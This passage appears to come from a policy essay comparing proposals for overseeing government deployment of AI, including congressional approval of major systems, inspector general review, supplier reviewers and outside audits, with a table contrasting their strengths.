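Some researchers would rely less on suppliers and their staff. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies are poorly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep the customer's data. It acknowledges that legislatures often lack access and technical capacity. It recommends stronger oversight between branches of government, with better tools for auditing AI systems and more use of AI by legislators.

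LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress should have to approve the most important AI systems in the executive branch. The Senate already confirms department heads. If a few AI systems could do nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who led it.

Under an approval requirement, the executive would need legislators' consent, much as the White House wanted the Justice Department's signature in 2004. The law did not require the attorney general's signature, but Congress could pass a law requiring its own approval. The requirement would also answer the Pentagon's complaint that nobody elected the engineers. But approving a system's design doesn't show legislators how officers use it a year later, and legislators with access do not always act, as the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records showed.

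Cleared inspectors could examine individual uses more closely, if they had the staff and independence that many inspector general offices have recently lost. They would usually judge a use by the law, so they would probably pass a lawful use that many engineers considered wrong.

| Proposal | Sight | Standard | Channel | Leverage | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's framework | A verdict without the facts | Two written rules | Reviewers inside the company | Refusals and the yearly count | The company's promise |
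| Refusing all classified work | Not needed | One simple rule | None | None | None |
| Third Opinion | None | Expert opinion | None | None | Anonymity |
| Richter and Kusner's audits | None | None | An outside auditor | The auditor's powers | A limit on what audits reveal |
| Cleared legislators and inspectors | Theirs, not the employees' | Mainly the law | For authorized complaints | Money and approval | Existing law only |

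Some of these proposals would work better together. Under Turner's proposal, reviewers would audit a sample of low-risk contracts every year. If they chose the sample with Richter and Kusner's method, managers would find it harder to tell a routine audit from one that an employee had prompted.

Congress could also require every supplier to classified networks to tell its engineers whether a deployment complied with the rules, and could declare those answers unclassified. That would settle the dispute over secrecy and stop a company from winning contracts by having no reviewers. But the reviewers might then have to apply rules Congress wrote, which could be looser than Turner's.
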